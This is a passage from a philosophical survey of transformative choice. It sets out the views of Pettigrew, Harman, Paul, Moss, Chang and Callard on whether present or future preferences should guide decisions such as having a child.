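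Pettigrew discusses a similar case about pregnancy. Deborah has decided to have a baby and can try to conceive now or in three months. She has a virus, and a child conceived while she has it would be extremely likely to develop an aggressive cancer around the age of forty. The virus will be gone in three months, and she now strongly prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably come to value that particular child above any she might have had instead, and be glad she didn't wait.

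He explains Deborah's mistake with two choices between books. In the first, he is choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel. He has read both before and knows that either will absorb him so much that he'll be glad he chose it, but he would now much rather read the romantic novel. In the second, he is indifferent between a bleak book and a frothy one. He will be glad of whichever he reads, but the bleak book will lower his spirits and the frothy one will raise them. The table gives invented numbers for all four books.

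| Book | Utility now | Utility after reading it | Utility he would then give the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic novel | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Spy thriller | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Frothy book | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Bleak book | 5 | 3 | 1 |

In every row, the book he has read scores higher than the alternative, so he will be glad whichever he chooses. Yet Pettigrew thinks he should choose the romantic novel in the first case and the frothy book in the second. After reading, he would be as pleased with the thriller as with the romantic novel, but he now prefers the romantic novel. He has no present preference between the bleak and frothy books, but he will be far more pleased with the frothy one. Whether he will be glad depends on the last two numbers in a row, but to choose he needs to compare the rows with each other, including the first column. As in Bykvist's marriage case, his later opinion of the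 book he didn't read has no bearing on the choice.

Deborah's choice resembles the first of these. She will love either child, and Pettigrew assumes that she would be equally pleased with either outcome. Her present preference for a child without the prognosis therefore decides the matter, and she should wait.

Pettigrew and Harman agree about Deborah, but for different reasons. Suppose she would love a child in danger more fiercely than a healthy one, and so would afterwards give that outcome a 10 instead of an 8. If she counts her later utilities as Pettigrew does, this is a reason to conceive now, and a large enough difference could outweigh her present preference. Harman would say that a preference arising from love for a particular child gives Deborah no reason to create that child, however strong it would be. Harman's verdict is more believable. Most people would be appalled if Deborah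 decided to conceive now because her child's illness would make her love it more.

Pettigrew's account of what being glad compares is the more convincing one, but he goes too far when he calls the reasoning "always deeply mistaken". Someone deciding whether to go for a run who thinks she will be glad she went usually also thinks she would regret staying on the sofa. Harman leaves open whether a person should always do what she would be glad to have done and would regret not having done. She can't find a clear case in which doing so would be a mistake, though she suspects there could be one if people can form reasonable aversions that work like love in reverse.

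### When the later self may know better

A new parent may say that holding her baby taught her the importance of family. If she means this literally, she is claiming to have discovered something that was true before the birth, as well as reporting a new preference. Someone deciding whether to have a child would then have the same reason to listen to her as to anyone better informed.

Pettigrew examines objectivism about value, which takes this kind of talk literally, and notes that Ralph Wedgwood defends something like it. On this view, there is one correct utility function. A person may not be sure what it is, so her own utility for each outcome is her expectation of its objective utility. Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band and now wants to study particle physics, has therefore changed her mind about a matter of fact. She was confident that a musician's life had great objective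 value, and now she is confident that a physicist's does.

Objectivism turns the question of whose values to use into a question about whose beliefs to use. Philosophers have a well-known proposal about a person's own future beliefs, Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. It requires a person's present credence in a claim to equal her expectation of her future credence in it. If she is certain that she'll be 70% confident tomorrow that it will rain on Saturday, she should be 70% confident today. If she thinks she is equally likely to be 60% or 70% confident tomorrow, she should be 65% confident today. In general, where P is her present credence function, P₁ to Pₙ are the ones she might have later, and w₁ to wₙ are her present credences that she will have each of them:

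P(X) = w₁ × P₁(X) + w₂ × P₂(X) + … + wₙ × Pₙ(X)

The motivation is that her future self will have seen everything she has seen and more.

Pettigrew's example is Effie, who is twenty and deciding whether to become a soldier. She has no strong preference. She knows that by thirty she will value an army career either very highly or hardly at all, and she thinks these equally likely. She also knows that enlisting won't affect how her values develop. Suppose the objective utility of being a soldier is either 9 or 1, and the objective utility of being a civilian is 5 in either case. At twenty, she has a credence of 0.5 in each possibility.

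Soldier: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5

Civilian: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5

At thirty, she will have a credence of 0.9 in one possibility and 0.1 in the other. If she has come to admire soldiering, her utility for it will be:

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2

If she has come to disapprove of it, her utility for it will be:

0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8

Being a civilian will still be worth 5 to her in either case. At twenty she thinks the two later selves equally likely, so her expected later utility for soldiering is 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 5. This equals her present utility for it, so she gets the same answer whether she uses her present values or her expected later ones. Pettigrew proves that present and expected later utilities are always equal when a person satisfies the Reflection Principle and thinks that what is valuable is independent of which state the world is in.

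What Effie expects to think has already shaped what she thinks now, so her later self isn't overruling anyone. But she might do better by waiting. If she could decide at thirty and lose nothing in the meantime, she would enlist if she then admired soldiering, for a utility of 8.2, and otherwise remain a civilian, for 5. The expected utility of waiting is 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.6, compared with 5 for deciding now. If the later self will know more, it makes sense to leave the decision to her when that is possible. Someone deciding whether to have a child can wait, but waiting won't give her the knowledge that only parenthood brings.

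Effie's values will develop in the same way whatever she does. Harman's potential reservist is in a different position because enlisting would produce her approval of army life. Suppose that if she enlisted, she would be 90% confident that soldiering has the higher value, and if she didn't, only 10% confident. She can't treat both opinions as knowledge, because the value of soldiering doesn't depend on whether she joins. At least one of her two possible later selves would be mistaken or right only by luck, and she has to judge which opinion would come from insight and which from getting used to a way of life.

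### Expecting to be misled

Reflection fails when a person expects to be misled, like the man who had eaten magic mushrooms. Pettigrew therefore considers a weaker principle, on which a person should match her credences to those she expects to have in the future only if she knows that they will be rational and that she will reach them rationally from her present ones. Fernando, who expects to lose interest in charity by the time he retires, doesn't have to defer under this principle because he regards the change as irrational.

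But rational people can also change their minds without learning anything. Pettigrew imagines that the evidence about a possible stock market crash makes any credence between 0.44 and 0.47 reasonable. Someone starts at 0.45 and drifts up to 0.46 over two hours without any news. If he knew he would drift, the weaker principle would require him to start at 0.46, but 0.45 was just as reasonable. Fernando's partner, Franklin, expects a similar change in his values. He can give a tenth of his pension to health charities, to educational charities or to neither. He now prefers health, but he knows that by retirement he will prefer education, as many of his relatives have. He thinks both preferences are reasonable and that the change will be too. It doesn't seem to follow that he should prefer education today.

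According to Briggs, Reflection follows from the rules of probability if a person is certain that her credences will change only because she learns facts and updates on them in the standard way. Learning what her future credence will be then amounts to learning the evidence behind it. Without that condition, her future opinion is evidence whose value depends on how reliable that opinion is.

Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec devised an example that makes this precise. Ten people judge a series of claims from the same evidence, each by a different method. On every claim, nine are right and one is wrong, and the one who is wrong changes unpredictably, so that each person is right 90% of the time. Someone who concludes that a claim is true therefore has a credence of 0.9 in it. She then asks one of the others, chosen at random, whether the claim is true. In 100 such claims, she is right about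 90, and in 10 of those she will pick the one person who is wrong. She is wrong about the other 10, and then everyone else disagrees with her. So if the other person disagrees, she is equally likely to be right or wrong, and her credence should fall to 0.5. If he agrees, she must be in the majority, and her credence should rise to 1. Both figures differ from the other person's credence, which is 0.1 if he disagrees and 0.9 if he agrees. Pettigrew suggests imagining that the other nine people are her own future selves.

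If objectivism is true, Franklin should treat his retired self's preference as testimony, decide how much it tells him about health and education, and then choose by his own revised opinion rather than simply defer. Pettigrew argues that this would be fair to the later self because both want to be right about what is valuable. He compares Franklin to someone who decides for a group whose members share utilities but have different beliefs. If she listens to everyone's beliefs and then relies on her own, the others may think her judgment poor, but they can't complain that she has neglected what they care about. They could complain if their utilities differed and she used only hers. So if values are not beliefs about anything, Franklin can be fully informed about his later self's preferences and still treat that self unfairly.

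### What objectivism has to assume

Pettigrew rejects the objectivist solution, though he accepts that there are some objective facts about value. Most people agree, for example, that the destruction of the world would be worse than a scratched finger. But the solution needs a fact about every comparison a person might have to make, such as whether a life among books is better than, worse than or exactly as good as a life in the countryside, or whether health matters more than education. It also needs a fact about how much better one option is than the other, because expected utility calculations use the sizes of the differences. He finds this extremely implausible. He allows that a more liberal objectivism might be possible if a person's values needn't be represented by a single utility function, but it would leave some comparisons open, and Aneri's might well be one of them.

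Harman's cases raise a difficulty that would remain even if every comparison had an answer. For an objectivist, a person's utility for an outcome is her estimate of how good it really is. But the woman who had a child at fourteen may be sure that waiting would have been better and still prefer the life in which her child exists. If her preference were such an estimate, it would contradict her belief, yet Harman thinks the preference is entirely reasonable.

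Harman concludes that a principle that may hold for beliefs doesn't hold for preferences. She calls the version for preferences Reflection for Desires: if a person reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she won't then be in a worse position to judge, she should prefer it now. A fourteen-year-old girl who has decided to conceive can expect to meet these conditions, yet she shouldn't prefer to conceive. Beliefs at different times all aim at the truth, so a well-placed later belief can guide an earlier one, but Harman denies that reasonable preferences always aim at what is best.

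An objectivist could answer that the mother's preference combines an estimate of what is valuable with loyalty to her child, which is not an estimate. This seems right, but it limits how far anyone should defer to her. A girl of fourteen should listen when the mother says that motherhood taught her how much patience a baby needs, or how little she misses going out, because she knows these things from experience. But the girl can believe that the mother wouldn't change a thing and still wait to have a child, since that preference partly reflects the mother's loyalty to her own child.

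A more modest objectivism, on which only some comparisons have answers, would also justify deference in some cases. In the version of the Russian's story in which he starts out despising the peasants, his older self is right about something his younger self missed, so the younger man would have had good reason to defer if he could have foreseen this. Aneri has no such reason unless there is a fact about whether conformity is better than self-direction. Without one, she would be more contented as a police officer than she is now, but her judgment about those values would be no better.

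## Paul: choosing in order to discover new preferences

Aneri knows which values she would acquire in the police, but someone deciding whether to have a first child may not know what she would come to want or what her life as a parent would be like. L. A. Paul thinks this ignorance undermines the usual way of deciding, even before anyone asks which self's values should count.

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, describes a couple who are healthy and well off enough to have a child. They imagine their lives with and without a child and choose whichever they think would be better for them. Guides for prospective parents recommend deciding in a similar way. Paul argues that neither choice is rational if the couple make it this way.

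The article circulated before her 2014 book, which puts more weight on whether such choices can be authentic. Together, the two works give this argument:

1. In the ordinary way of making a big personal choice, a person assigns each outcome a subjective value, which is the value of what it would be like for her to live it. She then takes the option with the highest expected value.
2. She works out an outcome's subjective value by imagining herself living it, which she can do only if she has had an experience of that kind.
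3. If she can't imagine an outcome in this way, she has no rational basis for giving it a subjective value.
4. For most people, having a first child is an experience of a new kind.
5. It may also replace the preferences by which they assess it.
6. So people who decide in the ordinary way whether to have a first child do not choose rationally.
7. They could rely on evidence about other parents instead, but that would leave out their own point of view, and the choice would not be authentic.
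8. So they can't make this choice both rationally and authentically.

Paul supports the second and third steps with a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that Mary couldn't have known beforehand whether she would find it joyful or frightening, or how intense the feeling would be. She was like someone valuing a lottery ticket without knowing the prize. Even if she had guessed correctly, it would have been by luck and not by rational estimation.

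Decision theorists have rules for people who don't know how likely the outcomes are, but Paul thinks these don't help someone who also doesn't know how good or bad the outcomes would be. One rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner in a Midwestern restaurant can follow it by ordering steak instead of an unusual seafood dish, because she has eaten good and bad meals before. A visitor to Australia who has never tasted Vegemite, or anything like it, can't follow the rule because she could list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible outcomes but wouldn't know how delicious or disgusting it might be.

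The sixth step follows without the fifth, because Mary's ignorance would be just as deep if seeing red didn't change any of her other preferences. Paul's argument combines two problems. The ignorance problem is that a person doesn't know how her later self will value an outcome. The authority problem is that, even if she does know, she must still decide whether to use her present values or her later ones. Paul's article is about ignorance, and she mentions changing preferences in a footnote as a further issue. Her book covers both problems.

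### Choosing for the sake of revelation

In her book, Paul proposes that people make these choices for a different reason, without giving up expected utility theory. A person can ask whether she wants to find out what being a parent is like, regardless of whether she would enjoy it. Paul calls the value of finding out "revelation". The choice is then between "discovering what it is like to have the new preferences and experiences involved" (quoted in Chang 2015, *Transformative Choices*) and keeping things as they are. Someone can want to discover new preferences without knowing what they will be, and someone who isn't curious can rationally decline.

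Paul's proposal gives the present self a preference she can act on. It also answers the authority problem in her favour, since her present curiosity makes the decision and her later preferences count only as something to discover. But becoming a parent involves much more than finding out what it is like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Pettigrew values finding out what parenthood is like at 4 and keeping his present life at 3. He should then adopt. The 4 doesn't include how good or bad the following decades as a parent would be for him, which Paul says he can't know.

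Daniel Villiger's survey of the debate, *Transformative Experience* (2024), which shares its title with Paul's book, reports that the proposal won little support. Paul argues that considerations such as money can't settle the choice, because the unknown subjective value of parenthood might outweigh them. Critics reply that it might outweigh the value of revelation too. They add that if revelation's value comes from having the new experience, it is also subjective and unknown in advance. If it comes from something else, such as having lived more widely, by Paul's own argument it can't settle the choice alone. Revelation also doesn't help someone choosing between two transformative options, such as having a child and entering a convent.

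A further difficulty is that people aren't curious about everything. Most people don't know what torture is like, and hardly any of them want to find out, because they expect it to be terrible. Whether someone wants to discover what an experience is like usually depends on a rough idea of how good or bad it will be. If a prospective parent has such an idea about parenthood, she isn't as ignorant as Paul's argument requires. If she doesn't, it is hard to see why she should want to find out what parenthood is like but not what torture is like.

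Chang thinks it odd to treat having a child as a choice about an experience, and odder to treat it as a choice about acquiring knowledge. Callard also rejects the proposal, for reasons connected with her account of aspiration. Curiosity seems a good reason to try durian, since the worst outcome is a bad taste. It can be one reason among others to have a child, but the child will still need care after the parent's curiosity is satisfied.

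### Similar experiences and imagination

If the couple aren't so ignorant, they may not need revelation. Harman's example was someone who had looked after a much younger sibling, and other philosophers point to more common experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nathaniel Sharadin notes that new parents typically lose sleep and money, and that many people, including graduate students in philosophy, know what this is like. Sharadin (2015) concludes that reasonable expectations are enough to make the ordinary way of choosing rational.

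Paul denies that spending time with other people's children teaches someone enough about what having their own would be like. A babysitter learns what it is like to hold a baby, but doesn't go through pregnancy and birth or the hormonal changes that come with them. People who dislike other people's children may love their own. Similarly, hearing that Vegemite tastes a bit like Marmite doesn't help someone who has never tasted Marmite either.

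Amy Kind (2020) argues that the difference is one of degree. Babysitting for the first time is fairly easy to imagine and being a parent is harder, but a person with a good imagination can work up from one to the other. Nomy Arpaly blames people's "crappy" imaginations, which often miss details they could in principle have thought of, such as that if a giraffe drank coffee, it would be cold by the time it reached the giraffe's stomach. The encyclopedia's entry suggests that such replies are weakest for someone who would gain or lose a sense, like a person blind from birth.

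Paul replies to Harman that having a first child might not be transformative for someone who had helped to raise a sibling. This protects her argument but narrows its scope, because each good example of a similar enough experience leaves fewer people to whom the argument applies. Chang goes further than most. She thinks that people can learn something about almost any experience by comparing it with others and consulting people like themselves, and so can give it a rough value. For example, a deaf person can know that hearing Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would be better than being skinned alive.

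That comparison establishes very little, because someone hesitating about parenthood wants to know whether it would be better than her life without children, not whether it would be worse than being skinned alive. The range of her rough value for parenthood may be too wide for her to tell. Chang thinks decision theorists have ways of dealing with rough values, but they disagree about what to do when two ranges overlap.

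Imagination also helps only with the ignorance problem. A man who can vividly imagine caring more about his child than about his friends still has to decide whether to give that preference any weight now, when he doesn't have it.

### The Mystery Closet

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, accept that a person can't fully know what a new experience is like before having it, but argue that she may still be able to estimate its value. In their example, Mary learns of a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives people an extremely rare experience. Thousands of people have tried it, all of them say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but it would be rational for her to go in.

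Their example is an objection to the third step of Paul's argument. The reverse also holds, since people who have never been tortured can rationally turn down an offer of a couple of dollars to undergo torture. Besides other people's reports, behavior is also evidence. Anyone who sees a dog chasing a gull along a beach can tell that it is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog.

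Paul agreed, in correspondence with Dougherty and his co-authors, that Mary could rationally accept the testimony about the closet, but replied that many transformative experiences are different because people vary so widely in how they value them. In a later symposium on her book, Paul (2019) adds that telling a woman she will be happier as a mother doesn't teach her what being a mother will be like, and that knowing this can matter to her.

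This is a large concession because, as Dougherty and his co-authors point out, when people's reports vary, the difficulty is an ordinary lack of good evidence. They borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is very hard to say how confident to be that the next object will be toothpaste, though everyone knows what toothpaste is like. They distinguish not knowing what a particular experience is like from not knowing which of several experiences one will have. They think much of the appeal of Paul's examples comes from the second kind of ignorance, which decision theory is designed to handle. When Mary wonders whether red will frighten or delight her, for example, she is asking which reaction she will have.

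Someone can choose rationally without knowing what her life will be like, though Paul is right that she can reasonably want to know this as well as how happy she will be. Mary might prefer to know what is in the closet before she enters, but she would be foolish to stay outside because she doesn't know.

Dougherty and colleagues don't claim to have solved the authority problem. Their point is that it arises whether or not the experience is new.

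### Spreading credence over possible utilities

Varied reports needn't prevent someone from making a calculation. Pettigrew proposes treating one's own utility as another thing to be uncertain about. He invents a survey in which 10% of parents give being a parent a utility of 10, 60% give it 3 and 30% give it −12. He has no better evidence about his own case, so he sets his credences to match. If he is certain that his application to adopt would succeed, he can calculate the expected utility of applying:

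0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

If he assigns a utility of 0 to life without a child, he shouldn't apply. He reaches this answer without imagining what parenthood is like, and that matters only if rational choosers have to get their utilities by imagining the outcomes.

The figures have to be on the same scale as his own utilities, which he can't take for granted. Using them also assumes that he should decide by his later values. The 10, 3 and −12 are parents' ratings of being a parent, so they estimate how he would rate it once he became one. Suppose he now gives being a parent −5, because he would see less of his friends, and becomes certain that as a parent he would give it 10. He is no longer ignorant of anything relevant, but his later utilities favour adopting and his present ones don't. Spreading his credence over possible utilities helps him to estimate the 10, but it doesn't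 settle whether he should use that or the −5.

### Authenticity

In her book, Paul objects that people who chose by such a calculation would be alienated from the decision. They would have given up making it for themselves, and their future would depend on "Big Data or Big Morality" rather than on their own deliberation. According to Villiger, Paul thinks the choice would be inauthentic even if they miraculously learned the correct subjective value without imagining the outcome. So the seventh step of her argument doesn't depend on the statistics being poor.

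Paul's article gives two examples. Sally has always thought that a child would make her happy, but she remains childless because she knows from the evidence that not having one will maximize her utility. Anne has always thought that a child would make her miserable, but she lives in a world where the evidence points the other way, so she has one to maximize her utility. Paul finds both cases bizarre. She notes that the real evidence about parents' satisfaction is mixed and controversial, and that, if anything, it suggested at the time that having children made people slightly less satisfied with their lives.

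Pettigrew replies that Paul treats using evidence about oneself as if it were deferring to others. Someone who follows the majority on a moral question because she lacks the courage to follow her own judgment isn't finding out what she herself thinks. But Pettigrew consults other parents because their experience is evidence about his own utilities. Dougherty and colleagues agree. They distinguish a choice that is first-personal because the person makes it by imagining things from the inside from one that is first-personal because she aims to satisfy her own preferences. They think only the second sense has much to do with authenticity, and it lets her get evidence from any source. They see nothing strange about Anne, who has simply learned that she was wrong about what would make her happy.

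Whether this is right about Anne depends on how she was wrong. She may always have wanted a busy house and a close family, and underestimated how well a child would provide them. Then the evidence shows her how to get what she already wants, and she acts on her own preferences by having a child. But if she wants quiet and solitude, and the evidence shows that parenthood would make her stop wanting them, she has learned about preferences she doesn't have. She could reasonably feel that acting on them would mean handing her life over to someone else. Paul has a point in this case, but it doesn't depend on the evidence being statistical, because Anne would have the same complaint even if she could imagine her later contentment perfectly.

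The happy vampires in Paul's book raise the same difficulty. One of them was a vegetarian who practised Buddhism and yoga until a vampire bit her against her will. Paul asks which preferences matter more, the ones people have before the change or the ones they would have after it. When the evidence is good, the ignorance problem largely goes away, but the authority problem remains.

Paul accepts that people ordinarily use more than imagination. In *Transformative Choice: Discussion and Replies* (2015), she discusses how they combine introspection with testimony and evidence. A sensible prospective parent seems more like this than like Sally or Anne. She talks to her friends, thinks about how she reacted to their children, and adjusts what she hears in light of what she knows about herself.

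### Moss on what statistics can teach

Sarah Moss has a different objection to choosing by the survey. In a 2018 book, she argues that a credence, like a belief, can count as knowledge, and that it can give someone a reason to act only if it does. Pettigrew explains her view with the chance that he will die in the next year. Someone who knows that 0.7% of living people will die in that time might have a credence of 0.007 that he will. But this person also knows that Pettigrew is 35 and male, and can't rule out that the death rate for such people is quite different, so the credence isn't knowledge. Moss compares this person to a driver who happens to look at a real barn in a county full of fakes. The driver correctly believes that it is a barn but doesn't know it, because he couldn't have told it from a fake.

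A survey of all parents leaves Pettigrew in the same position. The next table compares the parents in his invented survey with an invented group of adoptive parents, who are more like him.

| Utility of being a parent | All parents | Adoptive parents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% |
| −12 | 30% | 10% |
| Expected utility | −0.8 | 2.9 |

If life without a child is worth 0, he should not apply according to the first column, but should according to the second. On Moss's view, if he has seen only the first column and can't rule out the second, the figure of −0.8 can't be his reason for deciding against adoption. What he may do depends on how decision theory should treat a range of probabilities. On a liberal theory, he may take any option that is best on at least one probability in the range, so he may apply or not. On a conservative theory, he may take only an option that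 is best on all of them, so neither choice is permissible.

Moss supports Paul's conclusion that statistics are not enough, but for reasons Paul doesn't share. Pettigrew imagines a doctor choosing a treatment that cured 98% of patients in a trial and made the other 2% severely worse. Her patient might belong to some group for whom the figures are different, so by Moss's standard her credence isn't knowledge either. But the doctor is not choosing about her own life or facing a new experience, and for Paul the difficulty arises only in choices about one's own transformative experiences. Moss and Paul agree that the difficulty depends on what is at stake. Both would let someone who has tried neither Marmite nor Vegemite choose between them by asking what most people prefer.

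Moss's standard is a good reason to look for closer comparisons. Pettigrew should care more about what adoptive parents say than about what parents in general say, and the doctor should ask whether the trial included patients like hers. But everyone belongs to some group that nobody has surveyed. If people had to rule out every such group that might matter before statistics could give them a reason, hardly anyone could use statistics for an important decision. Most people would think a doctor negligent if she ignored a 98% success rate on these grounds. Even a survey of people exactly like Pettigrew would address only his ignorance. He would know that he would come to give parenthood a 10, but he would still give it −5 now.

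### Reasons other than what it is like

The couple in Paul's article choose entirely by what each life would be like for them. In *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), Bykvist and the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson point out that Paul's conclusion depends on this cultural paradigm of rational choice. Someone might want a child because she wants to continue her family, or because she thinks bringing up a child well is worthwhile even if it isn't much fun. She can give these things a value without knowing what being a parent is like. Villiger lists Bykvist and Stefánsson among several philosophers who think such values can be enough for a rational choice. Chang is another. She discusses Mike May, who regained some of his sight in 1999 after 43 years of blindness. She thinks the fact of being able to see, with all it would make possible, mattered more in his choice than the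 feeling of seeing.

Paul has two answers. One is that people in affluent Western societies do choose by subjective value, even if their ancestors had children because they needed an heir or more hands on the farm. This may be true of many couples, but it doesn't show that they have to choose this way. Her other answer is that the subjective value of an experience might swamp everything else. A woman who wants to continue her family might find parenthood so awful that nothing else about it mattered.

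An experience may turn out to be overwhelming, but expected utility theory takes account of how likely that is. If the mere possibility made a choice irrational, hardly any choice would be rational. Dougherty and his co-authors make a related point about Mary's first invitation to go on a date. Going on the date has a small chance of leading to parenthood, but Mary doesn't need to settle the value of parenthood before accepting. Someone who is trying for a child can't ignore the risk so easily, but she can ask how many parents find parenthood overwhelming.

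Villiger defends Paul's premise about swamping but rejects her conclusion. According to his survey, he argued in a 2023 paper that an unknown subjective value can always swamp the known ones. In the same year, however, he proposed that a person can choose both rationally and authentically, in Paul's sense of authenticity, by reflecting on her past and present desires and consulting testimony. This method mainly addresses ignorance, but because it starts from past and present desires, it seems to favour them over any that only parenthood would bring.

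In another paper, from 2022, Villiger assumes that people can't foresee such experiences and asks how they should approach them. He argues that optimistic expectations tend to make the experience better. Arvan had already recommended cultivating resilience and accepting that life can be planned only up to a point. This is good advice for someone who has already decided, but it doesn't help anyone decide, since a person could be optimistic about either life.

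Other critics think that Paul misunderstands decision theory. Yoaav Isaacs and others reply that on the standard theory people choose by their present preferences and don't need to discover their utilities first. The theory can then be used to judge a choice after the fact, however the person made it. Villiger gives the example of someone who will try for a child if it rains on her next birthday. Her choice counts as rational if having a child would in fact maximize her expected utility. This may save the theory from Paul's criticism, but it doesn't help the couple, who want to know how to decide.

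### Chang: committing oneself

Chang treats the authority problem separately. She thinks that in most transformative choices a person should go by her present preferences, once these take account of what she expects to prefer later. Someone who wants to remain childless might talk to parents who once felt the same and learn that she could be ecstatic with a child. She might then prefer to take the risk, or just become less firmly opposed to it. Aneri does the same when she raises police work from 3 to 5 because she cares about being content. Chang thinks the person's present attitudes, such as how much risk she is willing to take, determine how much difference the later preferences should make.

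Chang thinks Paul and Ullmann-Margalit have concentrated on the wrong kind of transformation. In their examples a choice leads to an event, such as the birth of a child, and the event changes the person. Chang is more interested in cases where a person changes herself by choosing. For example, a Hollywood plastic surgeon gives up her wealth to work as a volunteer doctor in a war zone. Chang thinks the surgeon may become a different person by making this choice, before she has treated a single patient.

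On Chang's account, a person who chooses in this full sense commits herself to one option, and the commitment gives her a new reason to take it. Most theories of rational choice rule this out. They hold that the reasons for an option must exist before anyone chooses it, because otherwise people could justify anything by deciding to do it. A man could give himself a reason to jump off a cliff by choosing to jump. G. A. Cohen objected to a similar view of Korsgaard's with the example of a Mafioso who resolves to shoot his enemy in the kneecaps. Chang calls her view hybrid voluntarism because it traces some reasons to the facts and others to the will. In her wider work, the main limit on creating reasons is that a commitment counts only when the other reasons have failed to settle the matter.

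This limit rules out the cliff and the kneecaps. It also means that a commitment can't justify the fourteen-year-old in conceiving, since she has strong reasons to wait. Aneri is a much better candidate because her reasons for the two jobs are nearly balanced, and so are her reasons for using her present or later values. Committing herself to being someone who thinks for herself would give her a new reason to become a conservation officer, while committing herself to the discipline of the police would give her a new reason to join them. Either way, her later values would be partly her own doing, which seems to answer some of Paul's worry about authenticity better than imagination does.

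But Aneri asked which job to take, and Chang's account doesn't settle which commitment she should make. Either would be permissible, and each would justify the matching choice. Chang may well be right that nothing more is available when the reasons run out. Her account also does little to settle how much a commitment should matter to a later self who has given it up. Parfit's Russian, for example, was thoroughly committed to his socialist ideals but wanted his land back in middle age.

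Commitment also has a more practical limit. The surgeon knows what it is like to treat patients and can decide today to treat different ones. A student who doesn't yet enjoy classical music can commit to it today, which gives her a reason to go to concerts, but she may still be bored at them for some time.

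## Callard: learning to hold a value one only partly grasps

A student who commits herself to classical music but is still bored at concerts has most of the work of learning to value it ahead of her. Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, thinks Paul and Ullmann-Margalit overlook this work because they concentrate on the decision. In a review of her book *Aspiration* for The Philosophers' Magazine, John Schwenkler notes that even these two critics of ordinary decision theory assume that deliberation ends in "a simple decision to be changed", after which the change proceeds on its own.

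Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, describes people who work to change themselves. One of them, Bill, has never been a fan of classical music, but he takes a class, listens to a piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He doesn't expect this to make him calmer or more impressive, and it takes time and money from things he already cares about. Callard calls this effort aspiration, which means working to acquire a value for its own sake while grasping only part of it.

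Aspiration takes time because valuing something involves more than believing it is good. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, Callard says that a person who values opera believes it is good, responds to it emotionally, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and thinks these responses are warranted. Callard believes that opera is valuable but does not value it herself, and people who know her would be mystified if she went all the way to Germany to hear it. Bill could believe on the first day of his class that music is valuable, but he can't acquire the other parts of valuing it by deciding to.

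### Becoming a parent by degrees

Callard thinks the same is true of becoming a parent. According to Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, she accepts that people have a "let's go for it" moment but sees it as part of a much longer change. Before trying for a child, a woman may have imagined it for years, read about it and watched other people's children. By then, in a passage quoted by Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a mother's preferences are "not yet fully her own; nor are they totally alien to her". Unlike Effie, Pettigrew's potential soldier, she can't learn the full value of motherhood by waiting, so she tries to decide as she would if she could wait until she knew it.

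This alters the problem of the two selves, because Callard's prospective mother is already between them when she chooses. The same idea helps explain a woman's grief when she finds that she can't have a child. Callard reads Paul as holding that such grief is irrational, and she rejects that view. If the woman had already partly acquired a mother's values, she has lost something she had begun to care about.

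Wolfson, whose long essay on the book is mostly critical, doubts that parenthood and music classes belong in the same category. Someone can drop a class, and a babysitter goes home at the end of the evening, but a parent can't stop being a parent. Many parents also report changing in an instant when they first met their newborn, which is hard to describe as work. Callard's account seems to fit learning a language or an instrument better than having a first child, though it may still describe the years before the birth.

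Callard's account also sets aside changes that a person foresees but doesn't intend, such as becoming jaded and cynical in a worthwhile job. She thinks a person would accept such a job only if the good they could do outweighed that drawback. Aneri's choice between the police and conservation is of this kind. She isn't trying to become conformist, so on Callard's account she would treat the change as a drawback and judge it by her current values.

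### The student in the music class

Callard's main example is a pair of students in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names them Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and doesn't care whether he learns to appreciate music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would reject any way of getting one that didn't help her to appreciate music. She doesn't yet enjoy music enough to listen without help, so she promises herself chocolate if she listens a little longer, or pictures herself walking into a concert hall as someone who loves what she is about to hear.

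Jane's reason for listening to the symphony is hard to state. If she said she was listening for the grade, she would sound like Brad. If she said that music is worth hearing for its own sake, she would be claiming a love of music that she doesn't have. If she gave both reasons, she would sound like someone who already loves music, and it would be odd for such a person to take a music appreciation class.

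Callard answers that Jane has a single reason with two sides. The proximate side, the grade or the chocolate, appeals to her as she is now. The distal side is the value of music as she will see it if she succeeds. Callard calls such a reason proleptic, meaning that the agent knows it is an imperfect version of one she expects to grasp later. It is more specific than Paul's reason, the wish to discover new preferences. Callard objects that Paul's reason would support emigrating just as well as having a child.

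### Other reasons for listening

Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, argues that more familiar kinds of reason can't serve this purpose. The most obvious candidate is a vague reason, such as wanting a pleasant evening without having settled on a restaurant or a film. Someone with that reason can fill in the plan herself and can tell whether the evening was pleasant. Jane, however, can't tell whether she is listening well, so she relies on other people's judgment, and she regards the vagueness of her goal as a defect in herself.

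Someone might explain Bill's interest in music by his wish to be well-rounded, but that wish is similarly vague. Callard asks how he got from it to music rather than something else. If he picked at random from the things that would round him out, he didn't arrive at music by reasoning. If music served desires he already had, he was pursuing it as a means to satisfying them. She thinks he more likely settled on music because he gradually began to see its value.

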